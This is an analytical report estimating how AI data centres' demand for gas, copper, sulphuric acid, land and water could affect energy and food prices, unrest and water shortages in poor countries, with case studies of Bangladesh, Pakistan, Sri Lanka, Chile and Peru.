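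Estimates of data centres' future gas demand differ widely. The International Gas Union, an industry association, expects them to need about 60 billion cubic metres (bcm) more worldwide by 2035. Tom's Hardware's *US AI data centers projected to become the fifth-largest natural gas consumer* reports a projection of 15 billion cubic feet a day for the United States alone, or about 155 bcm a year. At 50 percent efficiency, that would generate some 810 terawatt-hours, nearly as much as the IEA expects data centres' electricity use from all sources to grow worldwide between 2024 and 2035. The US projection is hard to believe unless the IEA's forecast is far too low.

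American demand is uncertain. *Trump and AI spark a natural gas boom* (Storrow, 2026) reports that the EIA nearly tripled its forecast of new gas power plants over the next few years. Yet the EIA still expects gas to supply a slightly smaller share of American electricity in 2027 than in 2025. Politics can also slow construction. The governor of Texas paused new data-centre projects on 3 August 2026, and the EIA cut its forecast for growth in the state's electricity use in 2027 from 14 to 6 percent, according to BIC Magazine.

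### The queue for turbines

Companies ordered 70 percent more gas turbines in 2025 than in 2024. Few manufacturers make large turbines, so buyers wait years for delivery, and transformers are also scarce. AI is only part of the reason for the surge in orders, which Kauf (2026), in *Powering the Digital Economy*, a presentation for the IEA, attributes to rising electricity use in general, combined with data centres in some regions.

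Data centres need more turbines than their electricity use would suggest. Many American developers cannot get a grid connection quickly, so they plan to build their own gas plants, with a total capacity of 47 gigawatts. The IEA calculates that they must install 30 to 70 percent more capacity than a site needs, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in load. But only about a fifth of the planned projects have started clearing land or building, and the IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts to be running by 2030.

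Utilities in poor countries are at a disadvantage in this queue. They order one or two machines at a time and may need months to arrange a loan, while a large technology company can pay a deposit at once. Until the machines arrive, utilities keep running their old plants. Suppose a delayed 500-megawatt plant would run 70 percent of the time and convert 60 percent of the energy in its gas into electricity, and the old plants convert 40 percent. The delay would then waste about 9 trillion Btu of gas a year, or roughly $90 million at $10 per million Btu. One late plant could cost Bangladesh about as much as data centres add to its gas bill by raising prices.

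Countries can avoid the queue by building solar instead. Analysts at Ember, an energy think tank, found that replacing planned gas plants in Southeast Asia with solar would cut generation costs by 60 percent, according to Reuters' *US-Iran war exposes cost of Asia's fossil fuel reliance* (2026). The Vietnamese company Vingroup asked its government for permission to drop an LNG power plant in favour of renewables (Gabbatiss, *Iran war analysis*, 2026). But large solar farms still need transformers, so a transformer shortage would delay them too.

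### When Europe outbid South Asia

Russia cut its pipeline gas to Europe after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, so Europe imported about 60 percent more LNG that year. The spot price in Asia went above $50 per million British thermal units at times. In July 2022 Pakistan asked for offers on ten cargoes and received none, and Bangladesh stopped buying on the spot market. Some of Pakistan's long-term suppliers cancelled cargoes, because the contract penalty could be much smaller than the profit from selling the gas elsewhere. Blackouts and inflation spread across South Asia.

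Rich buyers who badly need gas keep buying at almost any price, so the poorest buyers have to use less. Data-centre operators would also keep buying, because electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI chips. But Europe added tens of billions of cubic metres to LNG demand within months, while data centres will add about 23 billion cubic metres to gas demand over five years, mostly supplied through American pipelines.

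### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran blocked the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's LNG had passed. Attacks in March also damaged Ras Laffan in Qatar, the world's largest LNG plant. An interim agreement in June raised hopes of a quick recovery, but attacks on tankers resumed in July. In September Qatar told buyers that shipments would remain suspended into November and early December, according to The National's *Qatar extends LNG force majeure as Hormuz disruption threatens winter supply* (2026). The trader Vitol expects buyers to pay a lasting premium for the risk, according to gCaptain's *Iran War to Create Lasting Risk Premium for LNG Flow, Vitol Says* (2026).

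From March to October, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates shipped over 60 bcm less LNG than in the same months of 2025. Producers elsewhere added over 40 bcm, but mostly from new projects that would have opened anyway. The war cut supply by around 15 percent, from the roughly 400 bcm the world would otherwise have had in those eight months. If the elasticities sum to 0.25, the price rule gives a rise of about 90 percent. The Asian spot price averaged $21.50, roughly double its February level, so 0.25 seems reasonable for LNG as well as for metals.

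The war cut gas supply at a rate of about 90 bcm a year. AI's extra gas demand will not reach about 15 bcm a year until 2030, and most of that gas will not come from the LNG trade.

### Bangladesh and Pakistan

The war in 2026 tested two choices made after the 2022 shock: Bangladesh had signed more long-term LNG contracts, while Pakistani households and businesses had bought solar panels.

| | Bangladesh | Pakistan |
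|---|---|---|
| Dependence on imported fuel for power | 60%, up from 42% in 2021 | 25%, down from 32% before the Ukraine war |
| LNG imports, March 2026 compared with February | +16% | −68% |
| Spot tenders awarded | 32, March to June | 6, by about the start of August |
| Price per million Btu | $21.35 on average for the first 11 cargoes | $21.88 for a cargo in July |
| Power cuts | Up to five hours a day in March | Planned cuts across the country |

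Bangladesh's long-term gas suppliers stopped delivering within days. Its first emergency tender, on 1 March, drew no bids, and it then paid $28.28 per million British thermal units (MMBtu) for one cargo, according to Global Voices' *Bangladesh’s energy crisis worsens as US's war on Iran drags on* (2026). The first 11 cargoes cost about $880 million, double what they would have cost before the war. The government closed universities early, rationed petrol and gave power stations priority over factories for gas. It also waited too long to buy gas and save fuel, according to the Atlantic Council's *The global energy crisis and its impacts on Asian emerging economies* (2026). By the time it acted, spot prices had passed $25 per MMBtu and foreign reserves had fallen below $19 billion.

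Pakistan bought no spot LNG in the spring but bought some in the summer, when demand was higher. Reuters reported in mid-April that it had bought none, and credited solar power. About three months later, Russell's *Pakistan’s LNG Imports Under Pressure*, written for the think tank CSIS, counted six tenders awarded. LNG normally supplies about 20 percent of Pakistan's electricity, but in March and April it supplied only 4 to 6 percent. Coal made up part of the difference. Planned blackouts hit factories, shops and homes, although Reuters had expected power cuts to be minimal.

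Solar power still saved Pakistan $12 billion in oil and gas imports over four years, according to two research groups cited by Reuters. It also gave families with panels electricity in the daytime, but it did little for those without panels or, after dark, for anyone without a battery. Bangladesh kept more of its gas but spent scarce dollars to buy it.

Pakistan is also trying to attract data centres. In May 2025, when it had more generating capacity than it could use, the government set aside 2,000 megawatts for bitcoin mining and AI data centres. Running non-stop at that capacity, the mines and data centres would use about 17.5 terawatt-hours a year, more than a tenth of what the national grid supplies. During a gas shortage, demand on that scale would directly lengthen the blackouts, which American data centres cannot do.

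### Who protested in 2026

Protests depend more on the prices drivers and households pay, which governments often hold down, than on world prices. McCulloch, Natalini and colleagues (2022) found in *An exploration of the association between fuel subsidies and fuel riots* that 41 countries had at least one fuel riot between 2005 and 2018. Riots tended to follow large jumps in domestic prices. Countries that fixed the price of fuel were especially at risk, because when the subsidy became too expensive the government had to raise prices all at once.

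By early April 2026 at least 60 governments had taken emergency measures to protect consumers, and about 30 of them had cut fuel taxes. Bangladesh spent about $400 million on fuel subsidies in March alone. Indonesia promised to keep prices at their pre-war level until after the Eid holiday, although the cost threatened to push its budget deficit past the legal limit.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Iran War is Causing Energy Chaos in Asia* (2026) gives the best account of early unrest. On 13 March, police in New Delhi detained supporters of the opposition Congress party at a protest over the price and scarcity of cooking gas. Elsewhere in South and Southeast Asia, drivers, station owners and police fought in fuel queues.

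| Country | Energy problem in 2026 | Unrest reported |
|---|---|---|
| India | Expensive, scarce cooking gas | Protests in March, with detentions in New Delhi |
| Bangladesh | Petrol rationing and power cuts; army in charge of oil depots | None by 20 March, but the Council thought protests likely |
| Indonesia | Costly subsidies to hold fuel prices down | None by 20 March, but the Council expected protests once subsidies ended |
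| Pakistan | Planned power cuts, fuel queues | None reported |
| Philippines | Diesel price more than doubled; national energy emergency | None reported |
| Sri Lanka | Petrol rationing; fuel prices up 25–35% | None reported |
| Ethiopia, Kenya, Zambia | Severe fuel shortages by April | None reported |

"None reported" is weak evidence that a country stayed calm. The Council's article appeared twenty days into the war, and the later accounts by Gabbatiss, Russell and the Atlantic Council are mainly about energy policy, so they might well omit a protest. Zambian voters did re-elect their president later in the year despite the shortages.

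The known protests and fights were about petrol, diesel and cooking gas, and data centres use little of these. Many American gas wells also produce propane, a cooking gas, so extra drilling for data centres would, if anything, add to its supply. AI's demand for gas would affect a country like Bangladesh mainly through blackouts and the cost of electricity.

### What else Sri Lanka's collapse needed

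Sri Lanka's government fell in July 2022 after months of fuel queues and power cuts that lasted up to 13 hours a day. The country was already in financial trouble when oil became expensive. The government had cut taxes sharply in 2019, the country then lost most of its tourist income in the pandemic, and public debt rose from 94 percent of GDP in 2019 to about 119 percent in 2021. Foreign lenders stopped lending. The central bank kept paying old debts out of its reserves, which fell from $7.6 billion at the end of 2019 to $1.9 billion in March 2022. About $1.5 billion of the remaining reserves was a currency swap with China that Sri Lanka could not readily spend.

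The remaining $400 million or so would have paid for only about one month's fuel imports at 2026 prices. In April 2022 the government stopped paying its foreign debts. In July protesters occupied President Gotabaya Rajapaksa's residence, and he fled and resigned. Parliament chose a successor under the constitution, and the army did not take power. Even together, these causes brought down a government and caused severe hardship but did not lead to civil war or the collapse of the state.

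The same country faced another fuel shock in 2026, when it spent $368 million on fuel imports in April and $522 million in May. This time it had an IMF loan programme and had rebuilt some of its reserves. It also rationed petrol early, limiting motorcyclists to five litres a week and car drivers to 15, and arranged replacement cargoes from India and Russia. Queues shortened in April but were long again in May.

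In 2026 Bangladesh held just under $19 billion in foreign-exchange reserves, enough to cover about three months of imports, which economists usually treat as the minimum. The first 11 emergency cargoes cost about $440 million extra, a little over 2 percent of those reserves. By 2030, data centres' likely effect on American gas prices would cost Bangladesh at most $120 million a year, about 0.6 percent of its 2026 reserves, and AI would account for roughly two-thirds of that.

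## Food prices and unrest

Poor households in Bangladesh and Pakistan spend several times as much on food as on electricity, so higher food prices hurt them more than higher power prices. AI could raise food prices because data centres, copper mines and chip factories compete with fertiliser makers for natural gas and sulphuric acid, and with farmers for some land. Whether this could destabilize a poor country depends on how much it adds to food prices and how strongly food prices affect unrest. Most of what researchers know about this link comes from the price spikes of 2007–08 and 2010–11.

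### The riots of 2008 and the uprisings of 2011

Rice roughly tripled in price in the first months of 2008. Drought had cut Australia's wheat harvest, oil was expensive, and the United States was turning more and more of its maize into ethanol for cars. Protests and riots over food broke out in 48 countries, according to *Climate Change, Global Food Markets, and Urban Unrest* (Hendrix, 2013).

Haiti, which imported most of its rice, had some of the worst unrest. In April 2008 crowds tried to break into the presidential palace, several people died, and the senate dismissed the prime minister, Jacques-Édouard Alexis. In Egypt people died in queues for subsidised bread, and President Hosni Mubarak ordered the army to bake more. His government survived. Hendrix also counts Madagascar's president, Marc Ravalomanana, among the leaders whom high food prices brought down. But he lost office in 2009,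 after prices had fallen, and a power struggle with the capital's mayor probably mattered more.

In 2010 heat and fires ruined much of Russia's harvest, and Russia stopped exporting grain. Mozambique raised the price of bread that September, then reversed the increase after deadly riots. On 17 December Mohamed Bouazizi, a Tunisian street vendor, set himself on fire after officials confiscated his goods. President Ben Ali promised cheaper bread, milk and sugar on 13 January 2011, and fled the country the next day. Uprisings followed in Egypt, Libya, Yemen, Syria and Bahrain. Algerians also rioted over sugar and cooking oil prices in January, but the government cut taxes on both and stayed in power.

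### Is there a price at which riots start?

In *The Food Crises and Political Instability in North Africa and the Middle East*, Lagi, Bertrand and Bar-Yam (2011) argued that the timing of the unrest was linked to food prices. They marked the dates of riots reported in the news on a chart of the food price index, which is published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and tracks the international prices of a basket of foods. Most of the riots fell in months when the index was above 210. In their view, people put up with a bad government as long as it keeps them fed, but any incident can set off a revolt when food becomes unaffordable.

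"The Food Crises and Political Instability in North Africa and the Middle East" calculates that the chance of so many riots occurring by coincidence when the FAO Food Price Index was above 210 was less than one in ten million. In a more cautious test that counted all the Arab uprisings as a single event, the chance was just under 6 percent. That is about what one would expect if the index had been above 210 in 6 percent of the months since 1990.

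The three researchers had also warned the US government about food prices and unrest on 13 December 2010, four days before Bouazizi's protest. They next forecast that the underlying trend in prices would cross 210 for good in 2012 or 2013, bringing persistent and growing unrest. The index hovered near 210 in those years, but by 2015 it was about a quarter lower. The researchers had extended a cubic curve fitted to seven years of data, a method that tends to produce steep and unreliable forecasts.

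The odds of one in ten million also hold only if the riots were independent of one another. Nearly all of them happened during two price spikes, so they are closer to two observations than to sixty. The researchers chose the threshold of 210 after seeing when the riots happened. They attributed three of the five riots below it to local causes and called the other two early signs of rising prices. They did not look for local causes in the same way for riots above it. Journalists are also more likely to call a protest a food riot when food prices are already in the news. The same group's later paper, *South African Riots* (2013), extended the argument to South Africa in 2012, when platinum miners at Marikana were striking for higher pay.

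FAO has since changed the scale of the index, and 210 on the old scale is roughly 120 on the new one. FAO reports that the index averaged 132.0 in November 2026, and it has been above 120 most of the time since 2021. Governments fell in Sri Lanka, Bangladesh and Nepal during those years, but a threshold that prices usually exceed cannot predict when or where that will happen. Adjusted for inflation, 132 today is equivalent to about 90 in 2011, which is below the threshold.

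An extra half a percent on food prices from AI could start a wave of riots if there is a sharp threshold and the index is just below it, but it would add very little unrest if unrest rises gradually with prices.

### Separating cause from coincidence

Riots can raise food prices as well as result from them, for example by closing ports or frightening people into hoarding. To isolate the effect of prices on unrest, Bellemare (2015), in *Rising food prices, food price volatility, and social unrest*, used natural disasters, which raise world food prices by destroying crops but are not caused by riots. He estimated how much of each month's price movement disasters could explain, and found that unrest rose with that part of the price from 1990 to 2011. Larger price swings alone did not lead to more unrest.

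The method fails if disasters also cause unrest in other ways, such as when a government botches the relief effort. Bellemare also measured unrest by counting news reports, a weakness his study shares with that of Lagi and colleagues.

Both studies used world prices, which few people pay. Todd Smith, writing for the Center for Climate & Security (2014), argued that the global index was the wrong measure and instead used the monthly food prices that 47 African countries report for their cities. Using a method similar to Bellemare's, he found that a sudden rise in local food prices made urban unrest more likely in the same month. Because the results for global and local prices agree, the link between expensive food and protest in cities looks real.

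The countryside is different because many people there sell food. In *The Economic Origins of Conflict in Africa*, McGuirk and Burke (2017) used the same grid of Africa as Berman and colleagues and recorded which crops grew in each square. They separated battles for territory from looting, riots and attacks on civilians.

A one-standard-deviation rise in food prices made battles about 15 percent less likely where people grow food, as the opportunity-cost effect predicts. The same rise increased looting and riots in those areas by 17 percent, because food was more valuable to steal and people who had to buy it were poorer. Higher prices increased both kinds of violence in areas without crops. In a survey of more than 65,000 people in 19 countries, commercial farmers reported more theft and assault when food prices were high.

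McGuirk and Burke estimate that the price spike of 2004–08 lowered the probability of battles by 13 percent through its effect on food producers and raised it by 19 percent through its effect on food buyers, a net increase of about 6 percent. They could not detect the two opposite effects with any precision when they combined their data by country. They can also rule out African wars as the cause of the price rises, because the continent grows less than 6 percent of the world's cereals, according to the IGC's *Food fights*.

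### Why most countries stayed quiet

Every country faced the same world food prices in 2008 and 2011, but most had no uprising. *Global food prices, regime type, and urban unrest in the developing world* (Hendrix and Haggard, 2015) studied 55 large cities in 49 African and Asian countries from 1961 to 2010. It found that high food prices led to more protests and riots in democracies but not in autocracies.

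High food prices may cause more protest in democracies than in autocracies for two reasons. First, protest is safer in a democracy. Famine killed hundreds of thousands of North Koreans or more in the 1990s without a riot in Pyongyang, while Indians regularly protest over small price rises. Second, autocrats have more reason to keep food cheap in cities, because a crowd in the capital can overthrow them and farmers usually can't. Political scientists call this urban bias. Poor democracies have less reason to do so, because most of their voters live in the countryside and many of them gain when food is expensive. Hendrix estimates that during the 2007–08 food price crisis, a highly authoritarian government like Syria's was almost three times as likely to use price controls and consumer subsidies as a fairly democratic one like South Africa's.

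The effect was small even in democracies. The food price index that Hendrix used rose by nearly 100 points between 2003 and 2008, the largest five-year increase since the 1970s. He associates a rise of that size with about one additional protest per city every four years (0.26 per year).

The Arab uprisings are an exception, since they overthrew autocrats. Hendrix's explanation is that cheap bread was part of an unspoken bargain in which people accepted having no vote. President Anwar Sadat cut Egypt's subsidies in 1977 but restored them after deadly riots. Hendrix puts the cost of Egypt's subsidies at 1.4 percent of GDP in 2002 and more than 8 percent in 2011, although the later figure probably includes fuel. An autocrat can use subsidies to prevent unrest during a price spike only as long as the money lasts. Governments with fixed fuel prices faced the same problem.

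Other studies also find that policy matters more than the world price. Thomson (2019), in *Food Policy and Urban Unrest*, found no simple relationship between food taxes and urban unrest, but found more unrest under higher taxes in countries that were only partly democratic. *Public Policy, Price Shocks, and Civil War in Developing Countries* (2012) reports that food price shocks and civil war are related, but that the relationship disappears once the analysis controls for what governments did about prices. This result is hard to interpret because if a price shock leads to war by forcing a government to abandon its subsidies, controlling for the subsidies hides a real effect.

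### Gas and nitrogen fertiliser

AI can affect food prices most directly through its demand for natural gas. Factories combine hydrogen, usually from natural gas, with nitrogen from the air to make ammonia, the basis of nearly all nitrogen fertiliser. Making a tonne of ammonia takes about 35 million Btu of gas.

AI could raise food commodity prices by 0.1 to 0.5 percent by making natural gas, and therefore fertiliser, more expensive. Data centres could raise the American gas price by 2 to 8 percent by 2030, as estimated earlier, or 6 to 24 cents per million Btu. That would add $2 to $8 to the cost of a tonne of ammonia, which is 0.4 to 1.7 percent if ammonia sells for $500. The IMF estimated in 2022 that a 1 percent rise in fertiliser prices raises food commodity prices by about 0.45 percent within a year. Two-thirds of the resulting rise is attributed to AI, because AI accounts for about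 two-thirds of the growth in data centres' electricity use.

Even this estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that the world price of fertiliser rises by as much as American costs do. The world price depends mostly on factories in Europe and Asia that pay far more for gas, so a small rise in American gas prices mainly reduces American fertiliser makers' profits.

In the pessimistic case described earlier, all of AI's extra gas comes out of the LNG trade and the spot price rises by about 11 percent. If gas is 80 percent of the cost of ammonia in Asia, fertiliser prices would rise by 9 percent and food prices by about 4 percent. These figures are an upper limit, not a forecast, because American gas output is growing fast.

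### Sulphuric acid

Phosphate is the other major fertiliser that AI's suppliers could affect. It comes from rock that plants can hardly use until manufacturers treat it with sulphuric acid. Mining companies use the same acid to dissolve copper, nickel and cobalt out of some ores, and chip factories use a very pure form to clean silicon wafers.

Most sulphuric acid is made from sulphur, a by-product of oil refineries and gas plants, so a high price does little to increase its supply. Fertiliser makers have no practical substitute for the acid, and copper and nickel companies may be able to pay more for it, according to the International Fertilizer Development Center's *Fertilizer Crisis Response Bulletin #35* (2026). Competition for acid is therefore the most plausible way for demand for metals to reduce food production.

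The war in the Gulf disrupted sulphur supplies and made fertiliser more expensive to produce. The Middle East produces a quarter of the world's sulphur, and half of all seaborne sulphur passed through the Strait of Hormuz before the war, according to the IEA. The price of sulphur in China's Shandong province rose from 4,180 yuan a tonne at the start of 2026 to a record 10,353.5 on 16 June, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *China's Sulphuric Acid Production and Sulphur/Sulphuric Acid Imports & Exports* (2026). Making a tonne of diammonium phosphate (DAP), a common fertiliser, takes about 0.4 tonnes of sulphur, so the increase added around 2,500 yuan (about $350) to the cost of each tonne. In Hubei, a centre of phosphate production, acid output in the first five months of the year was 53 percent lower than a year earlier.

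China then suspended exports of ordinary sulphuric acid from 1 May. Its shipments fell from 242,500 tonnes in January to 980 tonnes in June. Chile, which uses the acid to leach copper, had been the largest buyer. India and Saudi Arabia, both big phosphate producers, had also bought it. India suspended its own exports of sulphur in July, though Argus Media's *India’s sulphur export halt to trim availability* (2026) forecast little effect because Indian shipments had already slowed.

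The shortage reached Africa and the Americas. South Africa imported 68 percent less sulphur in the first five months of 2026 than a year earlier (Argus Media, *S Africa sulphur imports fall by 68pc, acid output cut*, 2026). The American company Mosaic cut phosphate production in North America and Brazil because it lacked raw materials (Argus Media, *Mosaic to further curtail US, Brazil phosphate output*, 2026). In Zambia, one copper producer's acid costs more than tripled, and small-scale copper output fell by 35 percent in the first half of the year (Shanghai Metals Market, *Sulphuric Acid Shortage*, 2026). By October sulphur prices had eased somewhat, but supply was still tight (White, *Some relief in sulfur prices, but global supplies still constrained*, 2026).

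AI had almost nothing to do with this shortage. On Kpler's upper estimate, AI accounts for 200,000 tonnes of copper in 2026. Miners leach about a fifth of the world's copper. If they leach the same share of AI's copper, using a generous 5 tonnes of acid per tonne of metal, that takes 200,000 tonnes of acid. Nobody publishes a figure for chip factories' acid use, but if they used 2 million tonnes and AI chips accounted for a quarter of that, AI's total would be under 0.3 percent of the more than 250 million tonnes the world makes each year. If the elasticities of supply and demand sum to 0.25, that would raise the acid price by about 1 percent and the cost of a tonne of DAP by a few dollars.

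AI's demand for copper may even ease the acid shortage. Companies smelt most copper ore instead of leaching it, and a smelter captures roughly 3 tonnes of acid for each tonne of metal. The 160,000 tonnes of AI's copper that go through smelters would yield about 480,000 tonnes of acid, more than twice what leaching the rest consumes. China's Anhui province produced 20 percent more acid in early 2026 because of new smelters. The extra acid is less useful where local mines leach their ore and the nearest smelter is far away.

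Fertiliser makers can also use less acid. IFDC researchers found that mixing DAP with untreated phosphate rock can give yields similar to DAP alone in suitable soils, sometimes when DAP makes up well under half of the mix. Treating the rock with only part of the usual acid also works for some soils and crops.

### Land

Data centres take up little farmland, though the solar farms that power them would take more. Data centres' electricity use will grow by 465 terawatt-hours between 2025 and 2030. If solar farms supplied all of that growth and were all built on cropland, at 2 hectares per megawatt, they would cover about 530,000 hectares, or 0.03 percent of the world's cropland. Competition for irrigation water can ruin farmers near a data centre or a mine, but their harvests are too small to affect world crop prices.

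### Food prices in 2026

Food prices have risen much less than fuel prices in 2026. The World Bank expects energy prices to be 32 percent higher than in 2025 and food prices about 10 percent higher. It expects food prices to rise another 7 percent in 2027 (Nordqvist, *Commodity shocks are spreading from energy to food and metals*, 2026). FAO's food price index in November was 5.4 percent higher than a year earlier but had fallen for two months. It was 17.6 percent below its peak of March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine (Asharq Al-Awsat, *World Food Prices Extend Monthly Fall in November*, 2026).

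Large harvests explain much of the calm. FAO expects the world to produce 3,000 million tonnes of cereals in 2026, only 1.7 percent less than the year before, and American farmers have plenty of maize to export. But rice prices rose by 4.8 percent in November alone, and expensive fertiliser reduces harvests a season later. FAO says that high fertiliser and fuel costs are discouraging wheat planting in several large producers, and that South African farmers may plant about 10 percent less maize for 2027. According to MarineLink's *World Bank* (2026), the World Bank blames this year's price rises mainly on the war in the Middle East and trouble shipping grain from the Black Sea, and does not list AI among the causes. The bank also warns of the strongest El Niño since 1950.

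### Biofuels, a demand shock that did raise food prices

Ethanol is a guide to how large a new source of demand has to be before it moves food prices. Lagi and colleagues blamed ethanol for the steady rise in prices before 2011, and speculators for the peaks. Other economists' estimates of its effect vary. Donald Mitchell of the World Bank attributed 70 to 75 percent of the rise in food prices between January 2002 and June 2008 to biofuels and their knock-on effects, such as low grain stocks, speculation and export bans. Mark Rosegrant of the International Food Policy Research Institute attributed 30 percent of the rise in grain prices from 2000 to 2007 to biofuels.

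The American ethanol mandate required about 5 percent of the world's calories from maize, wheat, rice and soybeans. In the most careful estimate of its effect, Michael Roberts and Wolfram Schlenker (2013) calculated that it raised the prices of those crops by about 30 percent, or 20 percent after allowing for the residue that distillers sell as animal feed. The 30 percent figure implies that the elasticities of supply and demand sum to less than 0.2, so food prices react even more sharply to a shortage than the metal prices in the earlier examples.

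| Source of demand | What it takes | Rise in world food prices |
|---|---|---|
| American ethanol mandate (Roberts and Schlenker) | About 5% of calories from the main staple crops | 20–30% |
| AI, through American gas, by 2030 | A little of the gas that fertiliser makers use | 0.1–0.5% |
| AI, through LNG, if gas output does not grow | About 15 bcm from the LNG trade | Up to 4% |
| AI, through sulphuric acid | Under 0.3% of world acid output | Under 0.2% |
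| Data centres, through land | At most 0.03% of cropland | Under 0.2% |

AI might raise food prices by up to 1 percent by 2030, leaving out the LNG ceiling. That is about two points on the index that Hendrix used, which stood at roughly 200 after the 2008 spike. By his estimate, that rise would cause one extra protest every three or four years across all 55 cities in the study. A 4 percent rise, the LNG ceiling, would cause about one a year.

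## Water at data centres, chip plants and mines

AI can cause a water shortage in a fragile state only through something built there, such as a data centre, or through a mine there that supplies the AI industry with metal. Hardly anyone ships water in bulk, because desalinating seawater costs about a dollar a tonne, far less than carrying water across an ocean. Water therefore has no world price, and a shortage stays in one river basin or one city's pipes. By contrast, ships carry grain around the world, so a drought in Australia can make rice more expensive in Haiti.

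### Water withdrawn and water consumed

Water withdrawn is everything a site takes from a river, an aquifer or the mains, and water consumed is the part it does not return, mostly because it evaporates. The difference is largest at power plants. Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, reports that power plants withdraw from 0 to more than 200 litres per kilowatt-hour but consume less than 5, since many pump river water through the plant and return it warm.

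*Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that data centres evaporate about 75 percent of the water they withdraw, compared with 12 percent for other users of American public water systems. Five of the largest American operators consumed an average of 0.55 litres of water per kilowatt-hour of server electricity in 2024, with individual companies ranging from 0.10 to 1.36. Annual averages understate the strain on local pipes because many sites evaporate water only in hot weather. One planned site in Wisconsin expects to use about 87,000 litres on an average day but has requested 2.6 million for the hottest day.

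Estimates of the world total differ widely. The IEA puts all data centres' consumption at 560 billion litres a year, rising to 1,200 billion by 2030, according to the engineering firm Arup. *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, a UN University study (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026), estimates 4.5 trillion litres in 2025 for electricity generation alone. That is 10 litres per kilowatt-hour, twice Masanet's maximum for ordinary power plants, and the likely reason is hydropower. Reservoirs evaporate a lot of water, and analysts disagree about how much of it to attribute to electricity. In an American example from Masanet, the figure is 84 litres per kilowatt-hour if analysts attribute all the evaporation to electricity, and 4.3 if they subtract what would have evaporated without the dam and divide the rest among electricity, irrigation, flood control and other uses.

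Both totals are small compared with the world's loss of freshwater reserves, which the World Bank puts at an average of 324 billion cubic metres a year over two decades. The IEA's figure is 0.2 percent of that loss and the UN University's is 1.4 percent.

Chip factories rinse silicon wafers in ultrapure water, and finer circuits need more of it. The usual industry figure is about 8,300 litres for a wafer 30 centimetres across, or about 120 tonnes per square metre. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein et al., 2026) cites thousands of tons per square metre, which looks more than ten times too high. If a wafer yields 60 large AI chips, each takes about 140 litres, most of which the factory later discharges. By comparison, cooling a one-kilowatt chip for five years at 0.55 litres per kilowatt-hour consumes about 24,000 litres.

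### Copper against cooling

Chile's copper mines consumed 18.13 cubic metres of water a second in 2024 and produced 5.5 million tonnes of copper, according to *Consumo de Agua en la Minería del Cobre* (2025), a study by Cochilco, the state copper commission. That is about 104,000 litres per tonne. Most of the water goes to grinding ore, separating out the copper and storing the wet waste.

Based on S&P Global's figure for training centres, a 100-megawatt site contains about 3,900 tonnes of copper. The table compares the water needed to produce that copper with the water the site would consume in a year if its servers drew 100 megawatts throughout.

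| Use | Water consumed (million litres) | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Mining the copper, at Chile's average | 410, once | Mining regions |
| Cooling, lowest large American operator (0.10 litres per kWh) | 90 a year | Near the data centre |
| Cooling, average of large American operators (0.55) | 480 a year | Near the data centre |
| Cooling, highest American forecast Masanet found (2.5) | 2,200 a year | Near the data centre |
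| Power plants, at 2 litres per kWh | 1,900 a year | Near the power plants |

Producing the copper therefore takes about as much water as ten months of average cooling. Over 15 years, average cooling would consume nearly 18 times as much. Copper production would use more only if the cooling were almost completely dry.

Dry cooling blows air over sealed pipes, so it evaporates no water, but it uses more electricity. Rystad Energy's *Tech Thirst* estimates that for each kilowatt-hour the servers use, dry cooling saves 2.15 litres of water and needs an extra 0.30 to 0.74 kilowatt-hours. Desalinating that much seawater takes less than 0.01 kilowatt-hours. A data centre on a desert coast could therefore save energy by desalinating water and evaporating it. This is an option for Abu Dhabi, where developers announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in May 2025, but inland cities cannot do it. However, dry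 cooling is coming to need less extra electricity, because newer AI servers can run on coolant as warm as 45°C, and Masanet calculates that dry coolers can then cope with outside air of up to 40°C.

Chile's mines get a growing share of their water from the sea. Cochilco's *Proyección de la demanda de agua en la minería del cobre* (2026) projects that copper mines' use of inland water will fall from 10.9 cubic metres a second in 2024 to 6.7 in 2034, while their use of seawater nearly doubles. Copper mining takes about 4 percent of the inland water that Chile uses, according to Urenda's *Agua y Mineria* (2026), a presentation for the mining industry's association. Kpler estimates that AI uses at most 0.7 percent of the world's copper, so its share of Chile's inland water is at most about 0.03 percent. But much of the mining is in the Atacama, where even a small withdrawal can matter for a single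 oasis.

### Data centres in a drought

In 2023 a drought left Montevideo, Uruguay's capital, so short of water that the utility mixed salty estuary water into the supply. Residents then learned that a data centre Google planned to build nearby would need 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day. A researcher, Daniel Pena, had gone to court to make the environment ministry release the figure. Protesters blamed the shortage on industries that use a lot of water as well as on the weather. Google switched to a smaller, air-cooled design and began building in 2024, and the government completed its term.

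Google planned a data centre in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile, that could have drawn 169 litres a second from an aquifer during a drought that had lasted more than a decade. Residents campaigned against it from 2019, and Google offered to cool it with air. In 2024 an environmental court ordered officials to reconsider the permit in light of climate change, and Google said it would start the application again.

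Opposition has since spread. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, in the Arizona desert, refused to annex the site of a large data centre, and the developer turned to air cooling. In February 2026 communities in Johor, a Malaysian state with one of the world's largest groups of data centres, protested over water, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

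Fragile states have had little cause for such protests because they have few data centres. If data centres in DR Congo used one kilowatt-hour per inhabitant a year, about the upper limit for Africa as a whole, and evaporated 2.5 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, they would consume less than 300 million litres a year. At Chile's rate of water use, DR Congo's copper mines would consume that much to produce about 3,000 tonnes of copper, and they produce around 3 million tonnes a year.

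### Mines and water

The most violent disputes have been in Peru. Newmont, an American company, planned to drain mountain lakes for its Conga gold and copper mine and replace them with reservoirs. Farmers who depended on the water downstream went on strike in 2011. The government declared a state of emergency, the prime minister resigned within days, and five people died in clashes in July 2012. Newmont gave up the project in 2016. At Tía María, a copper project beside a farming valley, at least six people died in protests in 2011 and 2015. Its developer agreed to use desalinated seawater, and work at the site resumed years later.

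In the Atacama, opponents have relied more on courts. An Indigenous community's complaint about pumping from an aquifer led judges to restrict the water supply of BHP's Cerro Colorado copper mine, which stopped producing at the end of 2023. In 2026, an association of Indigenous irrigators appealed against the approval of another project in the Antofagasta region. The national water authority's report on the appeal (Dirección General de Aguas, 2026) lists six official opinions that its regional office had given on the project since 2023.

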